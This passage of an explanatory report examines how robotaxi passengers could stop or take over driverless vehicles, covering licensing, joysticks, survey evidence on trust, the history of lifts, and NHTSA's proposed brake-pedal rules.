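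Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV can also order a company that has problems to put a test driver or support staff back on board in certain conditions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must start with a safety driver and complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before commercial service, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles. The safety driver can therefore take over while the software is least proven, without every later passenger needing a licence.

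### Who could still ride

Manual takeover would require someone in the vehicle who is licensed to drive. Roughly three in ten people in the United States, counting children, have no driving licence. Many of them could still ride with a licensed companion, but they could not travel alone. Blind people and older people who have given up driving would therefore lose much of the benefit of driverless vehicles.

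The Mountain View Voice reported that many speakers representing disabled and elderly people at the Sacramento workshop attacked the draft for this reason. Teresa Favuzzi, who led the California Foundation for Independent Living Centers, said that requiring a licence would exclude people whose disabilities prevented them from getting one. She wanted regulators to hold manufacturers to safety requirements instead.

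The National Council on Disability (2016), which advises the US government, took a similar view. It endorsed Urmson's account to the Senate of a blind person who was tired of disabled people "not being able to access cars". Google had a commercial interest in repeating this, but disability organisations were making the same argument. A licence is not the only barrier, because someone who uses a wheelchair also needs a vehicle they can get into.

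People who have been drinking would lose access to robotaxis when they most need a ride. Some would take an ordinary taxi, but others might drive themselves, so a rule meant to make robotaxis safer could increase drunk driving.

Before each trip, a company would have to check who was fit to drive. It could scan a licence at booking, test the passenger's breath and use a camera to confirm who was in the driver's seat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 late-night bookings include somebody fit to drive. If the checks wrongly reject 3% of those bookings and wrongly accept 5% of the other 400, the company refuses 398 trips, 18 of them by mistake, and allows 20 with nobody fit to take over.

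Even a perfect check at the start of the trip that a passenger is fit to drive would not be enough, because a sober passenger can fall asleep ten minutes later. The vehicle would need the same fallback as a Level 3 car, which stops by itself if its driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

California sets a much higher standard for the people who test these vehicles. Its 2018 rules require training, three years' driving experience, no more than one penalty point and no drink-driving offence in the past ten years. They also exclude anyone who was at fault in a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. Many licensed passengers would not meet these standards, so a company that applied them to passengers would lose still more customers.

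Requiring a licensed person in every moving vehicle would also be a problem for empty cars. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million with passengers. Some of the other cars may have had staff on board, but Waymo would still have to pay people to sit in many cars on their way to a pickup, a charger or a depot.

A company could avoid most of these exclusions by making takeover optional. It could fit a steering wheel that unlocks only for a suitable passenger. Jessie Lorenz and her daughter could then ride alone, but the vehicle would have to be safe enough to make their trip without a driver.

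### Drivers and passengers in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes a "user-in-charge" from a passenger. A user-in-charge sits where they can control the vehicle, and must be fit to drive and respond to a takeover request. While the vehicle is driving itself, they are not to blame if it speeds or runs a red light. On journeys with no user-in-charge, everyone on board is a passenger, as the law reformers had advised.

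German law makes a similar distinction. Since 2017 it has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system drives, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay. In 2021 Germany also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, must be able to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but passengers have no such duty.

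A robotaxi passenger with a working steering wheel would fit neither system well, because they could read or sleep for most of the trip and then become the driver in the seconds after something went wrong. If the law made them responsible from the start, they would have to stay ready to drive, and the vehicle would no longer be driverless in the ordinary sense.

### Wheels, joysticks and hand-held controllers

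| | Fixed wheel and pedals | Stowable wheel | Joystick | Low-speed controller for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Space** | Takes up one front seat's space | Frees some space when stowed | Small, and two front seats could share it | Fits in a locked compartment |
| **Crash protection** | Well understood for adult drivers | Has to work with the wheel out or stowed | No steering column, but a rigid stick could injure someone | Little extra danger if staff secure it |
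| **If electronics fail** | A mechanical link can still steer | Usually depends on electronic steering | Depends on electronic steering and braking | Useless without a working connection |
| **Accidental use** | A passenger can grab the wheel | Unlikely while stowed | An elbow or bag can move it | Unlikely while locked away |
| **Training** | None for most licensed drivers | A few minutes | Practice before driving in traffic | A course for staff |

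A fixed wheel is the easiest to use, but the seat behind it is unsuitable for children. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that manufacturers design the airbag and steering column there to protect adults. The agency had proposed that a vehicle should not move under automated control with a child in that seat. It dropped the proposal for the time being because it wanted to know how much riskier the seat was than the front passenger seat, and whether the problem could be solved another way.

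*FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Blanco, Chaka and colleagues, 2020) lists two federal standards that deal specifically with the danger from the steering wheel. One covers protecting the driver from the steering controls in an impact, and the other covers how far those controls move backwards in a crash. A manufacturer that leaves out the wheel removes this hazard but still has to protect whoever sits in that seat.

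A stowable wheel would let a passenger stretch out when nobody needed to drive. But the designer would have to plan for a crash while the wheel is halfway out, when the airbag might be in the wrong place. And if the wheel takes three seconds to emerge, a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres before the passenger can start to steer. It would make more sense for the vehicle to bring out the wheel only after stopping.

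The designer has to decide what the vehicle does when the driver lets go of the joystick. Braking automatically is sensible at walking pace but could cause a rear-end crash on a motorway. Returning control to the ADS is better if the ADS still works. The joystick also needs its own power supply and a connection to the steering and brakes that does not run through the main driving computer. Otherwise, the fault or cyber-attack that made takeover necessary could also disable the joystick.

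A low-speed controller avoids many of these problems because passengers never use it. Attendants on some early automated shuttles used a hand-held one, similar to a games controller, to drive around obstacles. In November 2017, a lorry in Las Vegas slowly reversed into a Navya shuttle that had stopped for it. The shuttle needed to move, so a stop button was no use, and the attendant could not get the controller out of a storage compartment in time. American crash investigators mainly blamed the lorry driver, but they also said that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control.

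Locking the controller away prevents accidents and misuse but makes it slow to reach. The delay matters less when staff are recovering a stranded robotaxi than when a lorry is backing towards them. A company could keep a controller in each recovery vehicle and set a speed limit of 10 km/h in the robotaxi itself, so that a mistake with the controller couldn't override the limit.

Supporters of removing manual driving controls say they no longer serve a safety purpose. The R Street Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that rules about steering wheels and pedals reflect an assumption that a human would be driving. It wants regulators to judge whether a design is safe rather than whether it has the usual parts. This argument is convincing for a vehicle that never needs a person to drive, but such a vehicle may still need controls for the crew who recover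 it after a breakdown.

Cost is a fairly weak argument against fitting a wheel. NHTSA estimated that leaving out manual driving controls would save about $995 per vehicle, after allowing for extra equipment to protect the person in that seat. For a robotaxi that gave 20 rides a day for four years, that is about 3.4 cents per ride. Across the industry, NHTSA estimated savings of $2.5 billion for 2050, in present value at a 3% discount rate, if manufacturers sold 5.8 million vehicles without these controls that year, or about $60 million if such vehicles made up only 1% of sales. Robotaxi companies would probably lose far more money by refusing passengers who can't drive than by fitting wheels.

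### Driving with a joystick for the first time

The experiments suggest that people can drive reasonably well with a joystick, but they are weaker evidence that a passenger could do so without practice.

In *The Effect of a Vehicle Control Device on Driver Performance*, Haas and Kunze had eight men drive a simulated tank with a joystick and with a wheel and pedals. With speed capped at 15 mph, the men averaged 14.5 mph with the joystick and 14.7 mph with the wheel. With a cap of 45 mph, they averaged 38.4 mph with the joystick and 39.9 mph with the wheel. The type of control did not significantly affect the share of the time they kept the middle of the tank on the road.

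These results are encouraging, but each man had first practised for half an hour with the control he was about to use. That is longer than many robotaxi rides. With only eight drivers, the experiment could also have missed a difference that would matter in a narrow lane.

Keeping a car in its lane seems to be harder with a joystick than with a steering wheel. In *Driver Steering Performance Using Joystick vs. Steering Wheel Controls*, Andonian, Rauch and Bhise (2003) tested 12 drivers in a simulator on a straight highway, a winding road and a sudden double lane change. The drivers stayed in lane better with a wheel than with any of the joystick settings, but managed the lane change about as well with either. They did better with the joystick when it pushed back against their hands, as a steering wheel does.

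*Evaluation Of Active Sidesticks As Alternative Controls In Real Traffic*, a 2019 study from RWTH Aachen University, found only a marginal advantage for the steering wheel over joysticks (sidesticks). Participants accepted both controls equally and liked the smaller hand movements that the joysticks needed. This shows that a joystick can work outside a simulator. But these participants had come to drive, and a passenger in an emergency would have much less time to get used to it.

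The most worrying result comes from the experiment closest to a robotaxi takeover. In *Putting the Joy in Driving*, Large, Banks and colleagues (2017) removed or disabled a simulator's wheel and pedals and gave ten drivers and ten non-drivers a central joystick. Both groups liked the joystick and could generally manoeuvre with it, but five of the ten non-drivers hit another vehicle after an unexpected takeover request.

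Ten people are too few to give a reliable crash rate. If half crash, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%. Large and colleagues link the collisions to differences in where people looked, so the joystick may not have been the main problem, and an easier control would not teach a non-driver to check the next lane before moving into it.

How easily people can drive with a joystick depends on its design. *Joystick controlled driving for drivers with disabilities* tested 16 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, none of whom had driven with a joystick before. They had better control and found driving less demanding when steering and speed did not affect each other. Reducing the delay between moving the joystick and the car's response helped make the joystick very easy to learn. But the drivers with less arm and hand function seemed to find the forces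 from an active joystick disturbing, so the researchers recommended adjusting those forces for each person.

Someone who drives an adapted car can have the joystick adjusted to suit them once and then practise with it. A robotaxi might carry 20 different people in a day, and a joystick that suits one of them could be too stiff or too sensitive for the next. Tank drivers who used a joystick also wanted support for their arms. They pushed the joystick forward to accelerate, so a driver thrown forward by a sudden stop could accelerate by accident.

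Passengers could also steer with a device they were already holding. *Steer-By-WiFi (2018)* tested a 10.2-inch tablet as a steering control with 14 people in a simulator. They could respond faster to an urgent takeover request while doing something else, because they didn't have to put down one device and reach for another. This is a sensible idea because putting down a phone is a large part of the usual delay. But people who respond quickly may still steer badly, and a passenger's own tablet could run out of battery or lose its connection.

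A licensed adult could probably learn in a few minutes to move a stopped robotaxi slowly with a joystick. At motorway speed, a steering wheel would be much safer than a joystick for a first takeover, because the driver would at least know how it works.

### One trip under three designs

Suppose a robotaxi picks up three people at 10 p.m. Ruth is blind, her daughter Ella is 15, and their neighbour Sam has a driving licence but has drunk three glasses of wine. For part of the route, the car travels on a motorway at 100 km/h.

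| | Stop request only | Direct brake control | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may ride** | All three | All three, unless the company sets an age or sobriety rule for using the brake | Nobody, unless Sam is sober, awake and at the controls |
| **Equipment** | A button within everyone's reach, connected to the ADS | A brake control that bypasses the ADS, with a guard against accidental use | Driving controls, a protected driver's seat, checks on the driver and a way to stop if the driver fails to respond |
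| **Likely harm from a mistake** | A delay, or a stop in a bad place | A crash from behind | A crash with almost anything nearby |
| **Who should answer for it** | The company, unless the press was a prank | The company for the design, and perhaps the passenger for careless braking | The driver for their driving, and the company for the ADS and the handover |

If full takeover is mandatory, the trip can't happen. Suppose Sam drank water instead and is in the driver's seat under all three designs. The car starts to change lanes to avoid a broken-down lorry with no lights. Sam hasn't seen the lorry and thinks the car is drifting.

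With a stop request, the car can finish passing the lorry before it pulls over, so Sam's mistake delays them by a few minutes. With a direct brake control, he may stop the car between two lanes, with traffic coming up behind. If he takes the wheel and steers back, he may hit the lorry.

Sam can do more good if the ADS has failed to detect the lorry. Suppose he notices it 150 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If he brakes at 6 m/s², the car stops after about 106 metres, before reaching the lorry. If he presses a stop button and the ADS brakes gently at 2 m/s², the car is still travelling at about 66 km/h when it reaches the lorry. An urgent stop request could make the ADS brake as hard as Sam would, but only if it responded at once. With a steering wheel and pedals, Sam could brake that hard himself or steer around the lorry.

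This advantage disappears quickly if he isn't watching. If he takes another three seconds to look up from his phone and work out what is happening, the car hits the lorry at about 78 km/h even if he then brakes hard. He might still swerve around it, but he would have had little time to check the next lane. If he hit a car there, he could be held responsible for the crash as the driver, even though the ADS had put him in that position.

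## Whether a stop button raises trust

Most robotaxi passengers will never have an emergency, but knowing there is a stop button could still make them more willing to ride. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends passenger controls partly because it expects them to build public trust. That seems plausible, but there is little evidence that they do.

### Trust, control and riding

People use "trust" to mean at least four things. Trust in the vehicle is the belief that it will drive safely. Perceived control is a person's belief that they can affect what happens to them, whether or not they can. Willingness to ride is whether someone says they would take a trip, and riding again is whether they take another after their first.

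A nervous person might get into a robotaxi only because it has a stop button, without trusting its driving any more than before. Someone who trusts the driving may never look for the button. Another passenger may distrust robotaxis but keep using them because they are cheap, or because human drivers have made her uncomfortable.

A stop button most directly affects perceived control. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) suggests that passengers may feel more at risk than drivers because they can't intervene and may not understand what the vehicle is about to do. A button would let them intervene, but it wouldn't help them understand what the vehicle will do. In the paper's model, how the ride feels affects whether people intend to use such vehicles, and that intention predicts use.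 A button could therefore make passengers feel much more in control and still have only a small effect on how many ride.

Bhide and colleagues also list reasons to be careful with questionnaires. Many people rate vehicles they have never been in, and some tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

### What people tell pollsters

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Most (71%) said not too or not at all comfortable, 16% said somewhat comfortable, and only 7% said extremely or very comfortable.

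AAA, the American motoring organisation, polled 888 drivers in January 2025. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that 13% would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and about six in ten were afraid to. When AAA asked about robotaxis, 53% said they would not choose to ride in one.

Attitudes haven't improved much as robotaxis have spread. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) measures comfort with the vehicles and interest in buying them on a single 100-point index, which was 39 in both 2024 and 2026. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis over those years but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Train passengers have never been able to take over the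 driving, so people can evidently get used to automation without that option.

Other pollsters ask about something broader or narrower than trust. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans, "How enthusiastic are you, if at all, about the development of driverless cars?" About a third were very or somewhat enthusiastic. A taxi driver who trusts the cars could still answer "not at all" because they threaten his job. In Britain, YouGov found that 79% of 1,000 adults had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and that 59% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. If those 59% meant their answer literally, a stop button would not make them comfortable.

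None of these questions mentions a stop button. A few older and newer surveys do ask about taking over the driving, which is the control most drivers know. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), a survey of 1,301 adults, people said that these things would make them feel safer in a self-driving car:

- being able to take over if something went wrong (72%);
- a human backup driver (69%);
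- knowing that the car had passed rigorous testing and inspections (47%);
- seeing or experiencing a demonstration before getting in (42%).

Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, reported in 2018 that 84% of people wanted the option to drive, even in a self-driving vehicle. ITS Digest's *Increasing Awareness Causing Public to Rethink Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports that the other 16% would be comfortable without being able to take control. Since those figures add up to 100%, the question seems not to have included an option for people who would be content with a stop button. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that most people in Cox's latest survey still want the option of taking the wheel.

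Answers like these probably overstate how much people care about control. Respondents offered a free extra safeguard will say it would help, and they may imagine themselves taking over far more competently than people do in simulators. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports that 73% of more than 1,000 British drivers trusted their own judgement more than the car's systems.

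Control ranks lower when people name their own worries. Swansea Bay News reports a British poll in which 24% of people named safety and accidents as one of their biggest concerns, 18% named malfunctions and 17% named the loss of human control. Government rules may also reassure people. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reports that 61% of respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about sharing the road with driverless cars. The group that paid for this poll campaigns for such requirements.

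### Studies of control

Nobody seems to have published the ideal experiment, which would give passengers the same ride in the same driverless vehicle, with a stop button for half of them and none for the rest. The closest studies are about drivers rather than passengers, or about vehicles that all had the button.

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, showed 206 people with driving licences computer-generated pictures of the view from the driver's seat of an automated car. In one story, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. After each picture, people chose what to do, from leaving everything to the car to taking over the driving, and then answered questions about trust.

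People who trusted the car more also left more control to it (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their trust in one story predicted their trust in the other fairly well, but how much control they left to the car in one story did not predict how much they left to it in the other (a correlation of almost exactly zero). The researchers conclude that trust depends more on the person, and the wish for control more on the situation. For designers, this suggests that even a trusting passenger will want control at certain moments.

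The study by Tanevska and colleagues can't show that control raises trust, because every participant had the same choice of actions, and a stop button was not among them. The study randomly varied how much information the car displayed and which story came first. The correlation may exist mostly because distrustful people took over. The analysis is also preliminary, and the complaint in the paper's title came from one of only 14 participants who wrote their own answers.

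Having control isn't enough to make everyone feel safe. Suryana and colleagues analysed interviews with Tesla drivers, all of whom had a brake pedal and a steering wheel. They counted 26 passages in which drivers felt safe about how the car braked and 21 in which they felt unsafe. In seven of the 26, the car had not braked as the driver wanted, and two drivers said they felt safe anyway because they could quickly override it. All 21 unsafe passages were about braking the driver disagreed with, so how the car drove seems to have mattered more than having control.

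The most relevant study of passengers is *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (2020), for which Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had ridden a slow automated shuttle around a business campus in Berlin. A steward on board posed as an ordinary passenger, so the others thought nobody was in charge. Most interviewees felt safe, and the reasons they gave included the low speed, the company of other passengers and the emergency button.

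This is some evidence that passengers notice a button and find it reassuring. But every passenger had one, and people are not very good at identifying what made them feel safe. The vehicles moved at roughly jogging speed, so passengers might have felt just as safe without a button.

One much older experiment did vary whether people had a stop button, though not in a vehicle. In *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969), the psychologists David Glass, Jerome Singer and Lucy Friedman played loud, irregular bursts of noise to students. They gave some of the students a switch that would end the noise but said they would prefer them not to use it, and the students didn't. Afterwards, those who had the switch persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles and made fewer mistakes in proofreading.

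A control that nobody uses can still reduce the strain of an unpleasant experience. If the same is true in a robotaxi, a stop button could make every ride a little less stressful, and counting only useful presses would underestimate its value. However, the experiment used noise that could not injure anyone, and it measured persistence rather than trust. A passenger who has calmly ignored the button may also feel very differently once the car does something frightening.

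### Being able to adjust an imperfect algorithm

People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey looked for ways round this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked people to predict how well pupils had done in a maths test from facts about them. Participants could earn more for accurate predictions. Before starting, they chose whether to use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

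Only 32% of people chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% if they could overrule it on 10 of the 20 pupils. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. About two-thirds chose the model even when they could move its forecasts by only two percentiles, compared with fewer than half of those who couldn't change them at all.

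People were much more willing to use an imperfect system when they had a little control over it, and a little control had nearly as much effect as a lot. Both findings are encouraging for supporters of a stop button. If they also hold for robotaxis, a button that only requests a pull-over could win over almost as many passengers as a steering wheel would, at much less risk.

The comparison has several weaknesses, though. A bad forecast cost participants a little money, while a bad decision by a robotaxi can kill someone. The participants could adjust many forecasts during the task, but a passenger may never press an emergency button. A stop also ends the trip rather than adjusting it. Asking the car to drive more slowly, take another route or let the passenger out at the next corner would be much closer to moving a forecast by two percentiles. If Dietvorst's results do carry over, ordinary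 controls like these might increase acceptance more than an emergency stop would.

Participants also compared the model with themselves, since the alternative was to make their own forecasts. A blind passenger or a child can't drive themselves, and most other passengers would compare the robotaxi with a taxi driver, whom they can ask to stop but can't overrule.

Dietvorst and colleagues measured what people chose to use, which is closer to willingness to ride than to trust. Making adjustments may have led participants to feel responsible for the result without changing how accurate they thought the model was.

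### The lesson from lifts

Advocates of stop buttons often cite lifts as a precedent. For decades, many lifts had an operator, and some people were uneasy about riding without one. According to a popular account, the industry won them over partly by fitting a big red stop button.

In September 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike and office workers could not get to their desks. According to the market research company GWI, advertisements for automatic lifts then showed children playfully pressing the buttons and grandmothers riding safely. Manufacturers improved the control systems and added recorded announcements and mirrors, which reassured or distracted people. By the 1970s, automatic lifts were normal.

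GWI doesn't mention stop buttons, and the changes it does mention all came in over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. Building owners also had a strong reason to stop paying operators, whatever passengers thought. Someone who worked on the twentieth floor had to ride without an operator or climb the stairs. Widespread use shows that people put up with automatic lifts, but we would need surveys or passenger counts from the time to know whether the button helped.

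The timing doesn't fit very well either. Small apartment buildings had push-button lifts with no operator half a century before the strike. Lifts with operators commonly had an emergency stop switch too, so the switch was not a new feature introduced to replace operators.

ASME A17.1, the main safety code for lifts in North America, now requires the stop switch in an ordinary passenger lift to be key-operated or behind a locked cover. The switch is for mechanics and inspectors, and passengers have an alarm button and a two-way link to someone who can help.

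People usually give two reasons for restricting the stop switch. Pranksters stopped lifts for fun, and an attacker could stop one between floors to trap a victim. Passengers also had much less need for the switch once lift cars were fully enclosed and their doors locked during travel, because they could no longer get caught on a passing wall or floor.

This undermines part of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium director's comparison with lifts, because most people in a modern American lift can only call for help. If robotaxis developed the same way, they would end up with something like Zoox's call button.

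But the case for a stop button is stronger in a car than in a lift, because passengers can get out of a car stopped at the kerb but are trapped in a lift stopped between floors. Lift passengers can also stop at the next floor by pressing its button in time, which is much like asking a car to pull over, and no lift code has taken that away from them. The history of lifts is therefore a better argument against an emergency stop in a motorway lane than against a Pull Over button.

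### How a button could lower trust

A stop button that appears not to work may be worse for trust than having none. If passengers take a million rides, press the button on 2,000 of them and think it has failed in 5% of those cases, 100 passengers will be disappointed. A video from one of them could damage trust if it spread as widely as Mike Johns's did.

Many apparent failures of a stop button would be delays. If a car takes three minutes to find a parking place, the passenger can't tell whether it is carrying out the request or failed to register it. Besides the immediate feedback that the 2019 industry paper recommends, the car could show a running estimate of when it will stop. A passenger who knows that the car will stop in 90 seconds can also decide whether to wait or call for help.

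A prominent red button might also make passengers think about danger. This worry is reasonable but probably overstated, since many people are already thinking about danger before they get in. In JD Power's survey, 58% cited how a driverless vehicle would handle emergencies as a concern. Life jacket demonstrations also remind aeroplane passengers of danger, but few leave the plane. A company could also present the button as the ordinary way to ask to get out, and keep the red one small but easy to find.

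A stop button can raise trust without making the ride any safer, and trust is useful only if it matches how well the vehicle drives. Two robotaxi companies could fit identical buttons, one in cars that crash less often than human drivers and the other in cars that crash more often. If the button reassures people equally in both, it will lead some of them to accept the service that crashes more often.

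Too much trust is especially dangerous for people who still have to drive. *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people who use an automated car without encountering its limits soon overestimate it and become careless. Robotaxi passengers don't have to drive, but they might still leave their seat belts off, or assume they can always stop the car in time and so ignore the first signs of trouble.

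### Buttons that do little

Some everyday buttons do little or nothing. In 2004 The New York Times reported that New York City had switched off more than 2,500 of its 3,250 pedestrian crossing buttons but left them in place, and that people still pressed them. In the United States, a lift's door-close button often has no effect for ordinary passengers, because disability rules require the doors to stay open for a minimum time.

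A dummy button at a pedestrian crossing does little harm because the lights will change anyway. A dummy stop button is different because someone may rely on it. A passenger who smells smoke and presses it could lose seconds they would have spent calling for help or getting ready to leave. A company that fitted one to calm passengers would be deceiving them about their safety, even if they felt better on every ordinary ride.

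No robotaxi company is known to have done this, and the harder cases are buttons that do less than their labels suggest. The Cybercab's STOP button, for example, requests a pull-over and calls support, which is probably better than an immediate stop on a fast road. But a frightened person who presses a button marked STOP will expect the car to begin stopping immediately. Tesla explains the difference in its rider guide, which most riders won't have read. Zoox's Emergency Call Button is labeled accurately.

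One way to judge a label is to ask whether passengers who knew exactly how the button worked would press it sooner, press it later or use something else. If so, the label is misleading. By this test, STOP should become "Pull over and call for help". A button that works only while the automated driving system is working is harder to label, because few passengers know what that system is. "Ask the car to stop" would at least make clear that the car has to do the stopping.

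A modest label might reassure people less than a big STOP would. That is a reason to make the button more capable, for example by having the car begin to slow within a second, rather than to overstate what it does.

### The effect of riding

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. In Pew Research Center's survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Marketplace reports that Cox found 83% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi thought better of driverless vehicles afterwards.

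The gap in Pew's survey could exist even if riding changed nobody's mind. About 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car. Comfortable riders made up about 2% of all adults, and comfortable people who had never ridden made up nearly 5%. If the riders had felt the same way beforehand, roughly 30% of comfortable people had tried a driverless car, against about 3% of everyone else. People who like the idea would then be about ten times as likely to try it, which would hardly be surprising.

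Cox's figure is better evidence because it concerns a change in the same people. But those people had to remember what they used to think, and people tend to adjust their opinions to match what they have done, as Bhide and colleagues point out.

It is unclear how many Americans have ridden in a driverless vehicle. Pew found 5%, TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* found about 7%, and Cox found 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Cox's share would be nearly 50 million adults, which is hard to believe when Waymo gave 15 million rides in all of 2025, many of them to regular customers. Some respondents may have counted a friend's Tesla or an airport shuttle.

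Schwindt-Drews and colleagues avoided most of these problems by questioning the same 30 people before and after their first drive in a Level 3 Mercedes, on a German motorway at up to 60 km/h. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust rose from 4.8 to 6.1. They rated controlling the car with their hands as less important after the drive (4.7, down from 5.8), and their ratings for feet and eyes also fell by about a point each. Perceived safety rose only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance.

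The fall in those ratings suggests that some of the demand for controls comes from people who haven't tried automated driving, and that this demand will shrink once they have. The evidence is limited because the study had no comparison group, most of the drivers already liked technology, and the car had a steering wheel throughout. Nine of the 30 drivers felt they still had to monitor the car, although its design did not require it.

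In AAA's 2020 survey, far more people thought they would feel safer if they could take over than if they had a demonstration. They may have been wrong about what would reassure them, so a company that wants nervous people to ride might do better to offer a short free trip than to advertise a stop button.

The button's effect on trust is hard to isolate because Waymo and Zoox riders have always been able to ask the car to pull over. Some of the goodwill that riders report may come from knowing they could get out, but other riders probably never noticed the button.

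A large robotaxi company could settle much of this question in a few weeks without taking the stop button away from anyone. It could show a random half of its new riders where the button is and what it does, and give the rest the usual welcome message. After the ride, it could ask both groups how far they trusted the car's driving and, separately, how much control they felt they had, then count how many booked again within a month. If about half of new riders normally return, around 10,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. The company should publish the result even if the groups don't differ.

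## What regulators require

No U.S. federal rule requires a driverless vehicle to have a stop button, which is partly why the buttons differ so much between companies. Federal rules do require a brake pedal, but NHTSA wants to drop that requirement for vehicles that nobody on board can drive. The European Union doesn't require a pedal in such vehicles, but it does require a way for passengers to request a stop.

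### What NHTSA's brake proposal would change

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135 has covered the brakes of cars and light trucks since 1995. It requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under NHTSA's proposal of 26 June 2026 (docket NHTSA-2026-0728), both requirements would apply only to vehicles with manual driving controls. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* confirms that this would include automated vehicles that keep such controls, so a Waymo with a steering wheel would still need a brake pedal.

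The limits on stopping distance would stay the same. From 100 km/h, a car must stop within 70 metres with cold brakes. With hot brakes, it must stop within 89 metres in at least one of two consecutive attempts, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The parking brake must still hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes and stay engaged mechanically, so that a power failure can't release it.

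However, stopping distance would be measured from a different moment in cars without a brake pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the measurement starts when someone applies force to the pedal or, if there is no pedal, would start when the electronic command to brake goes out. Suppose a passenger presses a stop button at 100 km/h and the ADS looks for a place to stop for ten seconds before it brakes. The car would travel 278 metres in that time, which would not count towards its stopping distance. It could therefore travel almost 350 metres after the press and still meet the standard.

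Testers now press the brake pedal with a measured force, so they would also need a new method for cars without one. They would send an electronic command that the manufacturer specifies, but Automotive Testing Technology International points out that the industry has not agreed which signal matches a person stamping on the brake. It is also unclear whether testers should let the software compensate for hot brakes by applying them harder. Although these tests would check whether the brakes work, Sidley notes that NHTSA acknowledges its proposal doesn't address whether the ADS uses them at the right time.

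The proposal requires systems on board to activate the brakes. This is easy to justify, because a vehicle that could brake only on a signal from outside could not stop if it lost its connection. Automotive Testing Technology International overstates this rule by describing external signals as "strictly precluded". The wording AAMVA quotes from the proposal rules out only a system in which the signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle", so remote staff could still order a vehicle to pull over, as long as it can also brake without them.

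According to AAMVA, a passenger's stop control would not count as part of the braking system. Designers could therefore put the button on a touchscreen without having to meet rules written for brakes. But a vehicle whose stop button didn't work could still pass every test in the standard.

### Three statements about passengers

Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes two of the proposal's three statements about passengers and braking. The proposal says manual controls could be a safety risk because of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". It also says NHTSA expects passengers to have some means of directing the vehicle to stop, though the method "would likely vary by manufacturer". In a footnote, NHTSA takes "no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to direct a stop or how the automated driving system should respond.

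These statements are consistent if the first is only about controls that bypass the ADS. NHTSA can reasonably oppose a pedal that a drunk passenger could press, welcome a stop request that the ADS can delay until stopping is safe, and leave the details to manufacturers.

NHTSA's expectation has no legal force. If the proposal became final as written, a manufacturer could remove the pedal, give passengers nothing in its place and still comply with No. 135. The expectation is also hard to apply, because NHTSA has given no minimum for what counts as a means of stopping. For example, a Zoox passenger who taps the screen has to wait for staff to confirm the request, and it is unclear whether that meets the expectation.

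NHTSA plans to rely for now on its power to act against safety defects, and later on performance standards for the automated driving system. It can use its defect power against equipment that no standard covers, but it would usually need evidence that a design creates an unreasonable risk, and the clearest evidence comes from injuries that have already happened. It is also easier to show that a button failed than that a vehicle without one should have had it, particularly when the agency has declined to say what the button should do.

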